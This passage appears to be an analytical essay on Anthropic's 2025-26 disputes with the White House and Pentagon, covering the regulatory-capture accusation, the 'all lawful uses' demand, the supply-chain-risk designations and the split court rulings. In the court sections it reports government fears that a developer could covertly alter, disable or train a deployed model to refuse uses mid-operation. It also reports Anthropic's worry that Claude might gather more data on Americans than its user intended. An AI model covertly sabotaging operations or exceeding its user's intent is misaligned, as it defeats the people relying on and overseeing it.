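A month later, the dispute turned to regulation. Clark had argued in an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", that people were wrongly pretending AI could not threaten humanity. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means frightening the government into passing rules that Anthropic can easily afford to follow and its smaller competitors cannot. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quotes Sacks blaming the company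 for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei replied on 21 October. He wrote that Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, as had the Senate by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic preferred a single federal standard, he said, and had backed California's SB 53 because Congress was slow. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense.

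For SB 53, the exemption is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic is trying to crush small competitors, because the law's burdens fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals. Other state laws might still hurt startups, though, and Anthropic's warnings might encourage such laws. Axios noted that Sacks was open to a similar charge, since he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology interests.

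Amodei's list of the ways Anthropic had supported the administration began with its government work: the $200 million Pentagon agreement, the sale of Claude across the federal government for $1, and its use on classified networks. He was now using contracts that critics had held against Anthropic's safety claims to show that the company was a good partner to the White House. They did not win over Sacks, who was still accusing Amodei of regulatory capture in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

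## The Pentagon dispute over usage restrictions, late 2025 to December 2026

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the Pentagon, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Claude Gov had been running under restrictions since March, and the Pentagon had not treated them as a security problem.

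Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions, according to the District Court for the Northern District of California, but it kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From early December until March, Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael argued about the bans by email and exchanged draft contract language.

### The case for each side's terms

Amodei objected to autonomous warfare because Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for it, and a mistake could have grave consequences. That reason might no longer apply as the models improve, so it supports a temporary ban but perhaps not a permanent one.

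His objection to surveillance had more to do with gaps in the law. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency may lawfully acquire more scattered records than its staff could ever read, and a model could assemble them into a profile of each person. A contract for "all lawful uses" would allow that, so a promise to obey the law did not resolve the objection. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

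The secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, thought a supplier should not add its own limits. On 9 January 2026 he ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". His position is a reasonable one for a government, and nobody in the later lawsuit disputed that the Pentagon may choose its AI supplier.

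Michael also objected to the way exceptions would work. He stated in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for permission to cross one of its red lines. He considered this a demand for an "approval role" in operations, though the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. If Michael described the meeting accurately, commanders would probably not want to call a software company in the middle of an operation, and Anthropic's willingness to consider exceptions made its red lines less absolute than Amodei's public statements suggested.

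The terms were worth fighting over even though Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Once it delivered a model, the contract was nearly all the control it had left, and a breach would presumably have given it grounds to withhold the next model.

### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. The government does not dispute the account of Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who attended. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and the Pentagon's partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply what national security requires, to get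 Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the designation and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

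The same day, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Khlaaf had dismissed Anthropic's nuclear classifier in similar terms.

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon nevertheless ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but chose a law it rarely uses.

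### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and challenges to actions under them go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. It contested its designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in the Northern District of California. It filed the other case in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress reserved for that court challenges under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security.

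In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and set aside the § 3252 designation, but she did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation "during an active military conflict". On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one.

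The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and saw no resemblance to a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. Section 4713 is broader. Bot Mutiny reports that it covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" how a product is built or run and so stop it from working. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that such manipulation requires no bad motive. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant. It also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, so the rulings are compatible on the meaning of the two laws.

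They are harder to reconcile on the danger Anthropic posed. Michael's memo had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Lin gave great weight to the undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access a deployed model. She also noted that the government's account had changed. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to adopt it. The Pentagon had also given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while the usage restrictions were in force, which made it hard to believe that the restrictions made the company a threat.

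The D.C. Circuit majority was more concerned with the models the Pentagon would need next, since Anthropic shapes each new version through training. Katsas had raised this at oral argument in May, saying that AI would be "totally different" three months later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box".

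The majority was right that a contract for all lawful uses does not stop a developer from training its next model to refuse some of them, and that the Pentagon might discover the refusal at a bad moment. The government's lawyers argued similarly in California that Anthropic could "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" regardless of the contract's terms. Lin used this argument against the government, because it implies that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by signing. The worry also applies to every leading AI developer, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. In California the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the only difference it could point to was that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

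The judges disagreed most sharply about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology in their posts. Michael had complained in his memo of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", though the private talks had stayed respectful. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

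Lin's explanation fits more of the evidence, especially Michael's friendly email the day after the designation. But the refusal clearly mattered too, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and the government took these steps only after the company rejected the Pentagon's terms.

Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. She also found no sign that Hegseth had considered milder measures, which § 3252 requires. The D.C. Circuit majority considered any lack of notice harmless, because the Pentagon later sent Anthropic its materials, heard the company's response and stood by its decision. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to a slow inquiry into how each contractor used Claude.

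Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at oral argument, dissented. She thought the 2018 law covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because it lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and that Congress did not mean it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her worry is serious because the majority's reading has no obvious limit. Many software suppliers restrict how customers use their products, and nearly all of them control what goes into the next version.

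### The appeal and the Pentagon's exit

The D.C. Circuit's ruling is enough to keep Anthropic out of the Pentagon's supply chain, whatever happens to the California case. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the D.C. case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's main complaint, that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argued that the ruling conflicts with Lin's and that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required.

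Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when the words Congress used suggest that Congress had other threats in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, since the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Morse wrote on 20 November, and the court does not appear to have acted on the petition by early December.

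The Pentagon moved away from Anthropic while the appeals were still pending. In Constantin's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026), the Pentagon's chief technology officer confirmed that 90% of its classified AI work had left Anthropic by early September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported the next day that the rest would soon follow. A BBC report from early October, published in Spanish as Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), said that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools. Even if a court victory restored Anthropic's right to compete for Pentagon work, the Pentagon could still decline to buy Claude.

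Other officials had meanwhile been much friendlier to Anthropic. In April, Amodei and senior White House staff discussed possible collaboration on Mythos, a new Anthropic model. News reports that month said NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. Lin cited these contacts as a reason to doubt that the government really thought Anthropic was a saboteur.

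### Claude in military operations

The dispute also revealed more about the military's use of Claude. According to the D.C. Circuit's April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations". Prensa Libre reported that the Pentagon used Claude to analyse intelligence data through the Maven system. Neither account links Claude to a particular operation.

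Press reports link Claude to the US raid of 3 January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to reports that Anthropic put into the court record, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the raid. Michael complained in his memo that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and he took this as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Neither side disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before the designation, that the company had no objection to the use. Both sides therefore accept that a contractor used Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, but it was the press that identified the operation as the Venezuela raid.

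Michael also wrote that Anthropic's existing terms "clearly permitted" the use. If the press has identified the operation correctly, the company and the Pentagon agreed that Anthropic's restrictions did not prohibit helping to seize a foreign head of state.

Press reports that Claude was used in the 2026 war with Iran are likewise unconfirmed. It is also unconfirmed whether the military used Claude in the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

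### What the refusal did to the safety criticism

In February, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms knowing what Hegseth had threatened. The refusal is the best evidence so far that the company meant its limits, which critics had long suspected it would drop for government business. Anthropic risked far more than its Pentagon agreement. It later estimated that the full set of sanctions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

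Anthropic gave that estimate while asking a court for help. The government replied that the company's revenue had kept growing in the spring, but Lin had suspended the sanctions by then. In his memo, Michael accused Anthropic of exploiting the talks for "public relations", and Hegseth called its stand "corporate virtue-signaling". The refusal may well have won Anthropic some admirers, but the company could have gotten good publicity for much less money.

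The D.C. Circuit also received briefs supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior military officers, Catholic theologians and ethicists, the American Civil Liberties Union, and 149 former judges. Someone can think the government abused its power without having a view on whether Claude should be used in war, so these briefs are not all endorsements of Anthropic's safety record. The industry groups that backed Anthropic in California were worried about similar treatment of their own members.

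The limits Anthropic defended were far too narrow by the standards of earlier critics such as Cummings and AI Now's researchers. Anthropic had also been willing to give up most of its other restrictions in the negotiations, which gave these critics new evidence.

Amodei argues that the limits were meant to be narrow. In his February statement, he wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. In June, he said that if the military had used Claude in the Minab school strike, the use would not have crossed Anthropic's limits. He was probably right about the terms, since the ban on autonomous warfare does not apply when a person decides to strike, even if that person makes a terrible mistake.
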